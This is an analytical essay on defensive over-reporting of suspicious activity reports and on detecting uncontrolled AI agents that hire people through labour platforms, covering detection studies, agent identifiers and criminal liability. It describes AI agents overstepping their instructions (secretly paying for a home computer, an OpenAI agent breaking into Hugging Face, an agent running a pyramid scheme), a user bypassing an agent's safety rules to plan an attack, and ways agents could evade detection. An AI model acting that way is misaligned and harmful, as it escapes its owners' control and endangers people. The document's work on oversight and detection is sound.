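Defensive filing means reporting to avoid punishment for a missed report, not because the reporter thinks the report is useful. William Fox coined the term while director of FinCEN, according to BankersOnline. He had seen banks file more and more SARs on facts that didn't meet the legal test, often on the advice of their lawyers or risk managers. He thought their caution was somewhat justifiable, because no bank wants the government to make it look soft on terrorist financing. But he worried that the extra reports were diluting the database.

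Fox also said he heard too many stories of examiners judging a bank by the number of SARs that banks of similar size had filed. If examiners do this, each bank that files more raises the number that similar banks have to match. Under the current FFIEC manual, examiners should look at a bank's process instead, but a bank that files far fewer SARs than its peers may still expect awkward questions.

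### The crying-wolf model

The economist Előd Takáts worked out how this incentive affects the information in the reports. His IMF working paper, *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2007), became a journal article in 2011. The title refers to the fable of a boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when there really was a wolf.

The model has one bank, one government and one transfer, which is either legitimate or laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer. If it does, it sees a signal, high for laundering or low for legitimate, that is right more often than not. Suppose 1 percent of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90 percent of the time. A high signal then means about an 8 percent chance of laundering, and a low signal about 0.1 percent. So most transfers with a high signal are legitimate, and the bank can't be certain that one with a low signal is.

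Takáts assumes that a short form can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not the signal itself. The government then decides how hard to investigate, spending more when laundering seems more likely. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, but it doesn't fine the bank for reporting a legitimate transfer.

So the bank compares the cost of filing, *c*, with the fine it can expect if it doesn't file. The expected fine is *β* × *I* × *F*, where *β* is the probability that the transfer is laundering, *I* is the chance that the government uncovers laundering without a report, and *F* is the fine. The bank files whenever *β* × *I* × *F* is greater than *c*. What happens next depends on the size of the fine:

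- If the fine is very low, monitoring costs more than the fines it would avoid. The bank doesn't monitor, and the government gets no reports.
- If the fine is moderate, the bank monitors and files only on high signals. The government can concentrate on the transfers most likely to be laundering, and it prosecutes more of them than under any other fine.
- If the fine exceeds *c* / (*β* × *I*) for a transfer with a *low* signal, the bank files on everything. A report then tells the government nothing, and prosecutions fall back to the level they had when there were no reports at all.

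The very high fine leaves society worse off than no fine, because the bank pays for monitoring and paperwork that help nobody. Takáts calls the rise and fall of prosecutions an "Information Laffer curve", after the Laffer curve in economics, which shows tax revenue falling once rates get too high.

The model also implies that fines should go down when laundering becomes more harmful. A government that cares more about laundering investigates harder, which increases *I*. The same fine then puts more pressure on the bank, which may respond by reporting everything. On this reasoning, the heavier penalties that followed the September 2001 attacks could have been a mistake.

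### A bank chooses its cut-off

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers a year, of which 150 are laundering. Screening costs $5 per transfer and sorts them into three groups:

- 200 look very suspicious, and 40 percent of these are laundering.
- 1,800 look slightly odd, like a shopkeeper's daily deposits of $9,000, and 3 percent are laundering.
- 8,000 look ordinary, and 0.2 percent are laundering.

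A SAR costs $100 to file. If a bank doesn't report a case of laundering, there is a 5 percent chance that the case comes to light anyway and the bank pays a fine.

With a fine of $20,000, each unreported case of laundering costs the bank $1,000 on average. Filing is worth the $100 it costs only if the chance of laundering is above 10 percent, so the bank files on the 200 very suspicious transfers. With a fine of $2 million, each unreported case costs $100,000 on average. The cut-off drops to 0.1 percent, and the bank files on all 10,000 transfers. Suppose also that investigators can look into 200 transfers a year and, as in the model, can't tell one report from another.

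| Fine for a missed report | Reports filed | Share that are laundering | Cases found in 200 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0 (the bank doesn't screen) | n/a | 3 |
| $20,000 | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| $200,000 | 2,000 | 6.7% | 13 |
| $2 million | 10,000 | 1.5% | 3 |

The bank chooses the cheapest course in every row. When the fine rises from $20,000 to $2 million, the bank reports 70 more cases of laundering, but investigators find 77 fewer.

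Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. Lower fines alone are sometimes not enough, because when monitoring is expensive and filing is cheap, any fine large enough to make a bank monitor will also make it report everything. A fee discourages needless reports, while the fine still gives the bank a reason to monitor. The fee is arguably also fairer to other filers, because each extra report makes their reports a little harder to notice, and the bank that files it doesn't bear that harm. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole.

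In the example, a fee of $5,000 per report would bring the bank back to filing on 200 transfers even with the $2 million fine. The bank would pay $1 million a year in fees and still expect about $7 million a year in fines for the 70 cases it had fairly good reasons not to report. Cutting the fine therefore looks like the gentler remedy.

### Does the evidence fit?

Takáts compared the model with American data from 1996 to 2004. By one measure, fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Annual SAR filings by deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Meanwhile, prosecutions in which money laundering was the most serious offence peaked in 1999 and then declined.

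This fits the model but is weak support for it. The decline in prosecutions began before FinCEN imposed its first fines for missed SARs in 2002, and prosecutors' priorities may have changed after September 2001 for reasons unrelated to the number of reports. The comparison also assumes that the amount of laundering stayed about the same, which is hard to check. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and presents his recommendations as suggestions for debate.

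Better data comes from Italy, where the central bank houses the financial intelligence unit. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) combined the central bank's records of on-site inspections with data on the number and quality of the reports banks filed. It used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of action. The increase included both high-quality and low-quality reports.

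That result counts against the idea that any pressure on banks just produces useless reports. It is still compatible with Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting, because Italian banks may not have been under enough pressure to start filing on everything.

Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) reached a gloomier conclusion about Italy, which adopted a risk-based approach in 2009 that was meant to make reports more accurate. They found that bankers there were still likely to raise false alarms, and that the system seemed to sacrifice accuracy for deterrence. Both findings could be true, since a bank under pressure can file more good reports and still file many bad ones.

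Gara and Pauselli (2020), in *Looking at ‘Crying Wolf’ from a Different Perspective*, took up the more practical problem of how a supervisor could tell whether a bank reports too much or too little. They modelled the number of reports each Italian bank files from each province, using the bank's activity there and the local risk of laundering. A supervisor can then compare a bank's actual count with the model's prediction. This is fairer than comparing banks of similar size, as Fox's examiners did, but a bank that files more reports than predicted might just have unusually good analysts.

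There is little other evidence. Aziani and Nazzari (2023), in *What Do Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture?*, note that scholars have paid minimal attention to these reports, although the whole system depends on them. The Italian studies cover inspections, rules and local risk, but none isolates the effect of the fine's size, which matters most in the model. So the incentive to over-report is well established, but nobody has shown at what point larger fines start to reduce the number of launderers caught.

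### The case for volume

The investigators in the example have to choose among identical reports, but real SARs contain names, account numbers and a narrative. A tax investigator who searches for the landscaper by name will find his SAR whether the database holds five million reports or fifty million. Over-reporting harms her much less than it harms the review teams that read new filings for leads. Her search may also come years after the bank filed, too late to count in the yield figure for the year of filing.

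Analysts can also learn things from thousands of reports together that they couldn't learn from any single one. FinCEN's September 2026 analysis of investment scams run from overseas drew on 33,904 reports filed between September 2023 and December 2025 and identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Italy's financial intelligence unit has used reports to estimate that money laundering in the country amounted to 1.5 to 2 percent of GDP for 2018 to 2022, according to ANSA's *2018-2022 money laundering 25-35 bn* (2025).

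Reporting may also deter money laundering. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2020), in *Organized crime, suspicious transaction reporting and anti-money laundering regulation*, studied whether reporting made Italian provinces less vulnerable to laundering between 2009 and 2013, and assessed the risk-based approach positively.

These are good reasons to keep reports and to collect plenty of them, but they don't justify reports that the bank considers worthless. Defensive filings also inflate the totals in studies like FinCEN's, which add up what banks found suspicious rather than what turned out to be criminal. The argument that a report may matter someday can justify any amount of reporting unless somebody checks whether such reports ever do. Butler gives the example of marijuana businesses. Banks have filed SARs on them under special guidance since 2014, but there is still no clear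 public account of whether those reports led to anything.

### Attempts at repair

In their October 2025 answers, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they could do less work on deposits just under $10,000, follow-up reviews and records of decisions not to file. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to reduce the burden without making SARs less useful to law enforcement, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025).

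The answers clarify the rules but don't change the penalty for a wrong guess. In Takáts's model, the bank can't prove later that a transfer looked innocent at the time, and a written note is the closest thing a real bank has to such proof. A cautious bank will probably keep writing the notes even though it is allowed to skip them, or just file the SAR.

Richards told Butler that letting banks skip follow-up reports won't change the published numbers. That is true only of counts that exclude follow-ups. FinCEN's own higher total includes them, so it could still fall.

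The compliance rule that FinCEN proposed on 7 April 2026 addresses the incentive more directly. Once a bank has set up a proper programme, regulators would generally impose major penalties only for a "significant or systemic failure" in running it, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, a programme can be effective without detecting every illicit transaction. Other supervisors would have to give FinCEN 30 days to review an enforcement action before taking it, according to Pillsbury (2026).

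This is close to what Takáts recommended two decades earlier. He wanted supervisors to promise banks with good reporting records a certain period without fines. He also noted that banks felt threatened by the number of agencies that could punish them. But under the proposal, filing a needless report would still have no consequence for a bank beyond the work involved.

The Federal Reserve didn't join the April proposal, which the three other federal banking regulators issued alongside FinCEN. It published its own version on 7 July 2026, with the same focus on significant or systemic failures. Both were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster. In November FinCEN proposed a separate change to KYC checks on the owners of business customers, which WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes.

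It's not clear how much the new standard would reassure banks, since compliance officers are likely to remember the size of fines better than the legal standard behind them. TD's failures were systemic by any definition, so the rule wouldn't have spared it. Morrison Foerster notes that enforcement already concentrates on wilful misconduct and repeat offenders, such as UBS Financial Services, which FinCEN fined $125 million in August 2026. In October, Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion over illicit finance failures (Meizlish, 2026, *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine*).

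### Reports that AI drafts

Banks are beginning to use AI agents that take a case from the first alert to the finished SAR. Butler forecasts a surge in SARs as teams that now handle a few cases a week start handling dozens, and as smaller banks copy the largest ones. Richards thinks the technology guarantees more SARs but not necessarily better ones.

The government is encouraging banks to adopt AI. FinCEN's April proposal supports its use in compliance programmes. In June two senior House Republicans, French Hill and Warren Davidson, urged FinCEN to let banks use AI throughout those programmes, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026).

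Takáts warned in 2006 that technology would probably make reporting cheaper and so lead banks to cry wolf. In the example above, if the fine stays at the sensible level of $20,000 but AI cuts the cost of a SAR from $100 to $10, the cut-off drops from 10 percent to 1 percent and the bank files 2,000 reports instead of 200. Investigators can still look into only 200 of them, so they find 13 cases instead of 80. At $1 per SAR, the bank would file on everything.

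AI could also help by improving the bank's judgment. In the model, a more accurate signal widens the range of fines that work, because the bank can be more confident that a transfer with a low signal is clean. Investigators might use AI to read the narratives and rank the reports instead of choosing among them blindly. The outcome depends on whether banks and investigators get better at recognising laundering as quickly as SARs get easier to write.

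## Can anyone tell that a task comes from an uncontrolled AI agent?

An analyst looking at the landscaper's deposits has one thing to decide, which is whether they look like crime. Somebody reporting an uncontrolled AI agent would have to decide three things: whether an AI posted the task, whether the task is harmful, and whether any person controls the AI. The answers can come apart, as these invented cases show:

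| Task | Did an AI post it? | Is it harmful? | Does a person control the poster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop owner's agent hires a photographer, as she asked | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fraudster types out a request for 100 email accounts | No | Yes | Yes |
| The fraudster's agent posts the same request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The shop owner's agent, without asking her, pays someone to keep a small computer running at home | Yes | Not obviously | No |

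Only the last case belongs in a report about uncontrolled agents, but it looks hardly more suspicious than the photographer's job. The worker sees a small, legal, paid errand. A duty to report "suspicious AI tasks" would probably produce mostly reports of fraud and ordinary errands, because both are surely far more common than tasks from uncontrolled agents.

### Did an AI post it?

The most detailed evidence comes from RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people for errands. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, since one listing can have hundreds of places for the same job. Median pay was $25 per worker.

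Each listing carries an account identifier that shows how the poster connected to the site. People using the website posted 204 listings. Another 52 came from 18 API keys, credentials that let a program use a service directly, and 47 came from ten accounts using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. In total, 99 listings, or 32.7 percent, came through software channels.

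The site's server assigns the identifier according to the type of login, so a poster can't just pick a different one. But an agent that operates an ordinary web browser looks like a website user, so 99 is a minimum for software posting. It is not a minimum for AI posting, because a short script with no AI in it can post through an API key, and a person may be approving every step of what an MCP account does. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge both possibilities.

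RentAHuman also had a label for the type of poster, but it would not have helped a worker tell whether the employer was an AI. The label read "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels. Two of the rest read "other" and one read "founder".

Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for signs of automation in the listings themselves, such as posting in bursts. In the software channels, 41.8 percent of listings appeared within a minute of the one before, compared with 16.7 percent on the website. These figures don't separate listings by account, and software posting was heaviest in the site's first few days, which would shorten the gaps anyway. The figures for single accounts are stronger evidence. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings under three display names, one of which was "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds between listings.

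Another sign was the reuse of templates. The researchers compared titles and found 55 clusters of near-duplicates. Some accounts repeated requests for software work, phone verification or photographs with only small changes. People also copy and paste requests, so this is weaker evidence than the timing.

The clearest sign was the return address. Thirteen of the software-channel listings contained web links, and some of these included instructions to send results straight to a program. A few gave the address 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses for itself, so a worker who followed the instructions would have sent the results to their own machine. A person writing to another person would be unlikely to make this mistake, which suggests that software wrote the listing and nobody checked it.

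These listings asked people to phone a public institution, such as a library, and confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar class them as reconnaissance, because an attacker could use the same system to find out when a building is empty. They may be right, but the listings were among the least alarming requests on the site, even though they were its clearest case of automation.

### How much hiring was there?

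A task can be posted without anyone doing it. *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by Artificial Studio, a company that sells AI tools, summarises an investigation of RentAHuman by the German newspaper Die Zeit in early 2026. Christopher Helm, an informatics researcher, had found that anyone could access the site's internal data without a password. He downloaded about 500,000 worker profiles, of which more than 400,000 were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings.

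The journalist, Eva Wolfangel, also looked into the best-known AI employer on the site, a bot called Memeothy that had reportedly hired several people. Three of them told her they had contacted the bot themselves and made their arrangements on the social network X. When Die Zeit wrote to Memeothy through RentAHuman, the answers took more than a week, which suggested that a human was writing them.

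Employers on the site can book a worker directly or post a listing that workers apply for, so zero bookings may not mean that nobody did a job. Mehta and Deshkumar found some filled places, but their counts are inconsistent and put the share between 0.8 and 2.4 percent. Posters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of these had no worker recorded. Both investigations therefore indicate that the site had a great many applicants and very little work.

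Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* recounts how Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, tried to get hired. He cut his rate from $20 an hour to $5 and still heard nothing. He then applied for a $110 job delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic and was accepted almost at once. The job turned out to be a publicity stunt for a start-up. When he lost interest, the agent in charge sent him ten messages in about a day, some only half an hour apart, and then wrote to his work email. An AI did direct this task, which was harmless and had a company behind it, but Rogers had no way of knowing whether the company had wanted its agent to pester him.

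According to heise online's *Rent a human*, people write some of the requests on RentAHuman as well, and some are nonsense that probably serves to feed the hype. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles and invites clients to let an AI agent choose the worker. Given what Helm found, the number of profiles is a poor guide to the number of jobs.

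Agents also turn up on platforms that weren't built for them. In *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, says that agents create accounts and try to post jobs when someone has asked them for something they can't do alone. Brown called the volume small and said in March that the agents were "not very good at it", mainly because they didn't understand the work well enough to describe it. She expects their demand for workers to grow. The agents she described were working for clients rather than acting without a request.

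### Recognising an agent in a browser

An agent that uses an ordinary website provides no API key, so the platform has to recognise it by its behaviour. Two experiments in 2026 suggest this is possible for now.

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website they had built. The students typed slowly and unevenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. The agents pasted whole passages, filled in fields without typing, or pressed keys a few thousandths of a second apart, and they jumped between parts of a page where a person would scroll. One agent reported to the website that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows shortcut. A classifier trained on 50 such behavioural features distinguished agents from students, and the agents from one another, with almost no errors.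 Bot detection from Cloudflare, a large internet security company, caught only one of the seven agents.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from technical traces, such as the way a browser opens a secure connection. Some of the six agents tested got past every defence on the test sites, including puzzles designed to keep bots out. The traces still distinguished all six from people and from one another, and attempts at disguise often made an agent easier to spot.

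These results come from agents that mostly weren't trying hard to pass as human. When Wang and colleagues asked the agents to type instead of pasting, Claude did, but left less than a thousandth of a second between keystrokes. A designer could add random delays to make the rhythm more human, and Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people. Even a perfect detector of this kind would flag the shop owner's agent each time it looked for a photographer.

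### Is the task harmful?

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 listings and separately marked the ones that posed a security risk. They then wrote seven screening rules, which looked for:

- requests to create accounts
- shared passwords
- payment or contact outside the platform
- help with one-time passcodes
- impersonation or demands for confidentiality
- many places at low pay
- paid following on social media

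Together the rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which the researchers had judged abusive. The rule for many places at low pay flagged 35 of the 52, including the one false alarm.

These rules check for abuse in the same way whoever the poster is. One listing they were designed to catch offered $15 for opening a new email account and registering it with a phone service. It had 15 places and drew 87 applications. It came through the website, so the poster may well have been a person. Flagging it makes sense for stopping fraud, but is probably a mistake if the aim is to find AI agents. The rules would also miss the errand with the small computer, which involves one worker, a normal price and no passwords.

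The test was also easy. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after they had finished labelling, and describe this as a safeguard against circularity. This order kept the rules from influencing the labels, but it let the labels influence the rules, and anyone who has just read 51 abusive listings can write keywords that match them. A fair test would run the same rules on listings posted a month later.

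The safeguard was incomplete. After the rules caught two listings that one researcher had considered borderline, the two researchers looked at them again and counted both as abusive. If they had counted them as harmless, there would have been three false alarms. They also left obvious spam and test listings out of the count of false alarms, although a platform's staff would have to spend time on any that a rule flagged.

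The totals don't add up either. The six classes of abuse in the paper contain these numbers of listings:

| Class of abuse | Listings |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts and credentials | 8 |
| Standing in for someone else, such as in a job interview | 4 |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 |
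| Total | 35 |

Every abusive listing was supposed to get a class, and two of them got two, so the total should be at least 51. Mehta and Deshkumar don't explain the difference. It probably comes from the rule for many places at low pay, which accounts for 34 of the 51 correct flags. One would expect most of those listings to be classed as social media manipulation, but that class has only five. The researchers may have marked other low-paid mass-hiring listings as a risk without putting them in a class. If only the 35 classified listings are abusive, at least 17 of the 52 flags, about a third, were false alarms.

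The reported agreement between the two researchers also looks too high. They give a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they disagreed on 24 listings, and if about 17 percent of all listings were abusive, kappa would be roughly 0.72. That is still respectable, and most of the listings they describe are plainly abusive. The study is good evidence that simple rules can catch crude fraud on a new site with no moderation, but its exact figures are less reliable. Mehta and Deshkumar also point out that a careful poster could get around the rules by rewording a request or splitting one large listing into several.

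### Is anyone in control?

The closest thing to a test of whether a person is controlling an agent comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish agents running on their own from agents that people were prompting. The software behind most of them activates an agent every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, and a person's prompts should make the timing less regular.

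Li measured how regularly accounts posted with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 percent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 percent that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The other 29.9 percent were unclear.

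A security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, which provided a check because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, well above their usual share. That suggests their owners were paying attention, though it doesn't show that the owners were writing the posts.

Other data from the same site make irregular timing look like a poor sign that a human owner is intervening, because a fast program can evidently produce it too. *Form Without Function* (2026) applied the same measure to the 100 most active agents and found 99 of them irregular. Most acted every few minutes or faster, and one performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do. These counts seem to include comments, which Li left out, so the two studies don't strictly contradict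 each other.

Better statistics wouldn't fix a more basic difficulty, which is that an agent running by itself is not necessarily uncontrolled. The shop owner may set up her agent on Monday and ignore it until Friday, and it may do exactly what she wanted the whole time. An agent that has gone beyond its instructions could post at any rhythm. Telling the two apart requires comparing what the agent did with what its owner allowed, and the platform normally sees only what the agent did.

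The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has the same problem. It proposes seven indicators that an AI system is escaping control, and lists recruiting human help under one of them, the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Every agent on RentAHuman is recruiting human help, because the site exists for that, so the indicator is useful only to someone who knows whether the agent had permission.

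Mehta and Deshkumar found one account that may have belonged to an uncontrolled AI agent. It posted seven requests for software and design work under the names "Cursor Agent" and "User", apparently from inside a programming tool. They suggest that the developer using the tool might not have known about the requests, but say they can't rule out that a person was behind the account. Further study of the listings probably wouldn't settle the question, but the developer could easily answer it.

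### The base rate

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The base rate is how common that thing is among everything examined. Nobody knows the base rate of uncontrolled agents on labour platforms, so the following numbers are only an illustration.

Suppose a platform handles a million tasks, 100 of which come from uncontrolled agents. A test catches 90 percent of those 100 and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, meaning it wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless tasks. It would correctly flag 90 tasks and wrongly flag 9,999 of the other 999,900, so about 0.9 percent of its 10,089 flags would be correct.

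If an analyst spent 20 minutes on each flag, the time FinCEN allows for a bank's review of a case, reviewing them all would take about 3,360 hours, or 37 hours for each uncontrolled agent flagged. A platform that faced bank-style fines for missed reports might skip the review and report every flag.

Catching more of the agents hardly helps. A test that found all 100 would still be right in only 1 percent of its flags. The false-positive rate matters much more:

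| False-positive rate | False alarms | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 100 | 90% |

Half the flags will be right only if the test wrongly flags no more than 90 of the 999,900 harmless tasks, or about one in 11,000. No study of AI agents so far is large enough to show that a test is that accurate. The seven rules on RentAHuman wrongly flagged one of 252 harmless listings (0.4 percent), but with so few listings the true rate could be above 2 percent. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on about 110 sessions by students. Even a test that made no mistakes on that many sessions could have a false-positive rate of nearly 3 percent. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in 11,000, researchers would need to run a test on about 33,000 harmless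 tasks without a false alarm.

A second test could help a lot if it were independent of the first. If the platform put its 10,089 flagged tasks through another test with the same accuracy, about 81 tasks from uncontrolled agents and 100 harmless tasks would remain, so 45 percent of the remaining flags would be right. But the available signs are not independent. A lawful program that posts in bursts probably also reuses templates and includes a return address, so it would fail all three tests. Asking the owner would be a more independent check, because the owner knows something that isn't in the listing.

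These figures depend on the guess that 100 in a million tasks come from uncontrolled agents. If 10,000 did, almost half of the flags from the same test, with its 1 percent false-positive rate, would be correct. If only ten did, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

### Identifiers for AI agents

If agents carried reliable identification, a platform would have less need to guess. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this problem. Part of the aim is to keep logs that would let an organisation trace an agent's action back to the agent and then to the person who gave it permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. *Advancing Standards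 for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) notes that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. If such logs existed and platforms could consult them, platforms could use them to help judge whether anyone is in control of an agent.

The most concrete proposal is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard by Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google. The agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent uses the secret key to sign every request it sends to a website, and includes the address in the request. The website fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. It can then recognise requests from the same source and limit or block them, much as it does with network addresses today.

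A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key signed the message. Meunier and Major say it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. Signing is voluntary, and an agent with a bad reputation can start again with a new web address. They write that the standard "targets honest clients" that want websites to recognise them.

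This is why identifiers are more useful to lawful agents than to agents that hide. The shop owner's agent benefits from signing its requests because a website may admit a known agent and block an unknown one. An agent avoiding notice has no reason to sign, and a website can't treat every unsigned request as suspicious as long as most people and many ordinary programs send only unsigned requests.

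Identifiers could still help indirectly, by reducing the number of tasks to test. If signatures let the platform in the example above set aside 900,000 of the million tasks as the work of known and trusted agents, the 1 percent test would raise about 1,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, and 8 percent of its flags would be right. This assumes that all the uncontrolled agents are among the remaining tasks, which is doubtful. When the shop owner's agent hires someone to run a computer at home, it signs the request with the same key that it used to hire the photographer. An agent that oversteps its instructions while working from its owner's account still has valid identification, so the platform could set its tasks aside with the trusted ones.

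Other identifiers have their own weaknesses. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that a model fingerprint, a code computed from the model's weights, can't single out one agent because all agents built from the same release share it. A name is even weaker evidence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical intruder whose logs give its name as a version of Claude. That name wouldn't show that Anthropic sent the agent, which might be working for almost anybody. Names can also change, as with one RentAHuman account that used three in two weeks.

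To protect privacy, some engineers are working towards less identification. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a website tell wanted from unwanted automated traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. This might suit a website that only wants to limit its traffic, but an investigator would have no identified sender to question.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to find the owner of an agent that doesn't identify itself, without the agent's cooperation. Most capable agents send what they read to a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which logs it under a customer's account. An authorised investigator could plant an unusual phrase, such as a made-up reference number, in a message that the agent will read, then ask the company to search its logs from a short period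 for that phrase. A match would identify the account. If the owner might be filtering out strange phrases, the investigator could instead use an unusual combination of topic and tone that the agent needs to do its job.

In experiments, the method worked almost perfectly when the agent's owner wasn't trying to evade it, and it held up well against owners who were. It addresses a gap that became obvious in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which couldn't tell from the traffic whose agent it was. The method can't screen a million tasks, because it starts with an agent that someone already suspects, but it could identify the customer behind that agent. The company running the model could then ask the customer whether the agent was supposed to be doing this. The method doesn't work if the model runs on computers the agent's operator controls, because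 no outside company then has a log to search.

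## Could freelancers and labour platforms do the reporting?

Neither a worker nor a labour platform normally knows what an AI agent's owner told it to do. Each sees a different part of the agent's activity:

| | Worker | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the messages about it | Yes | Yes, unless the chat moves elsewhere |
| The place, object or person involved | Yes | No |
| Other tasks from the same account | Only public listings | Yes |
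| Login method, payment details and posting pattern | No | Yes |
| Tasks the agent places on other platforms | No | No |
| The owner's instructions | Only if someone mentions them | Only if it asks the owner |

The worker's main advantage is being there in person. In February 2026 a listing on RentAHuman asked for someone to meet "my human David" outside Soho House in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, quotes it in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026). Whoever took the job could have asked David whether he had ordered the Pepsi. An agent might also reveal in the chat that it is acting on its own. Krook imagines one saying that its human wanted one thing but that it has decided to ask for another. The platform would also have the message, but probably nobody there would read it.

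The platform's main advantage is its records, including the payment details. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, written by a lawyer who signed up to RentAHuman, reports that the site pays through ordinary cards and bank transfers. If the client also pays that way, the money comes from an account whose holder a bank has identified, and an investigator can start with that account holder.

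### An attack divided into errands

In Krook's best-known example, a user bypasses an AI agent's safety rules and has it organise a terrorist attack. The agent hires five people: one to buy fertiliser, one to buy a backpack, one to rent storage space, one to find out where a major sporting event is taking place, and one to buy tickets to it. Every errand is legal, and none of the workers has any reason to be suspicious. Even a bank analyst relies on noticing something unusual, and renting storage space is not unusual.

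The platform could do better if all five errands came from one account and somebody looked at them together. But an agent could find the event and buy the tickets itself, then place the other errands on different sites, so a platform might see only the backpack errand.

The JURIST author gives a second example, in which someone tells an agent to find out all it can about a person's daily routine. One worker confirms when the person leaves a building in the morning, another photographs an address they visit in the afternoon, and a third notes which car is outside a house at night. The author argues that nobody at the platform would see enough to understand what was going on, since payment goes out automatically when each task is complete. That may well be how such a site runs, but the platform would still have all three listings in its database if they came from one account. Software could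 look for clusters like this, though it would also flag estate agents and delivery firms.

Both examples have a person behind them who wants the result, so neither involves an uncontrolled AI agent. Krook gives another example that does, in which a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find that it has hired people on Fiverr to set up a pyramid scheme. These workers would have a better chance of noticing, because they register the company and organise its meetings over several weeks.

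### Who is liable now?

Krook mainly asks who would be guilty. Under English law, someone who is unknowingly used to commit a crime is an "innocent agent", and the criminal who used them is responsible. In one old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The man was guilty of murder and his wife was not. A worker who unknowingly helps with an AI agent's crime is in the wife's position. But if the AI agent came up with the crime by itself, nobody is in the husband's position, because the law doesn't recognise an AI system as a person who can intend anything.

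Krook considers five scenarios: an agent that turns to crime while pursuing a lawful goal, a user who wants a crime committed, an anonymous user, a group of users, and agents that recruit other agents. In each, he assesses the liability of the user, the developer, the worker and the AI agent, which makes 20 combinations. He finds clear criminal liability in only one, the user who deliberately has an agent commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on what someone knew or intended, or on whether they were negligent, and in the other nine he finds no liability.

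This count makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine combinations without liability involve the AI agent, which nobody can prosecute in any scenario. Only four of the 15 combinations that involve people or companies carry no liability. In all five scenarios, the worker's liability depends on whether they knew about the crime, and deliberately not asking may count as knowing.

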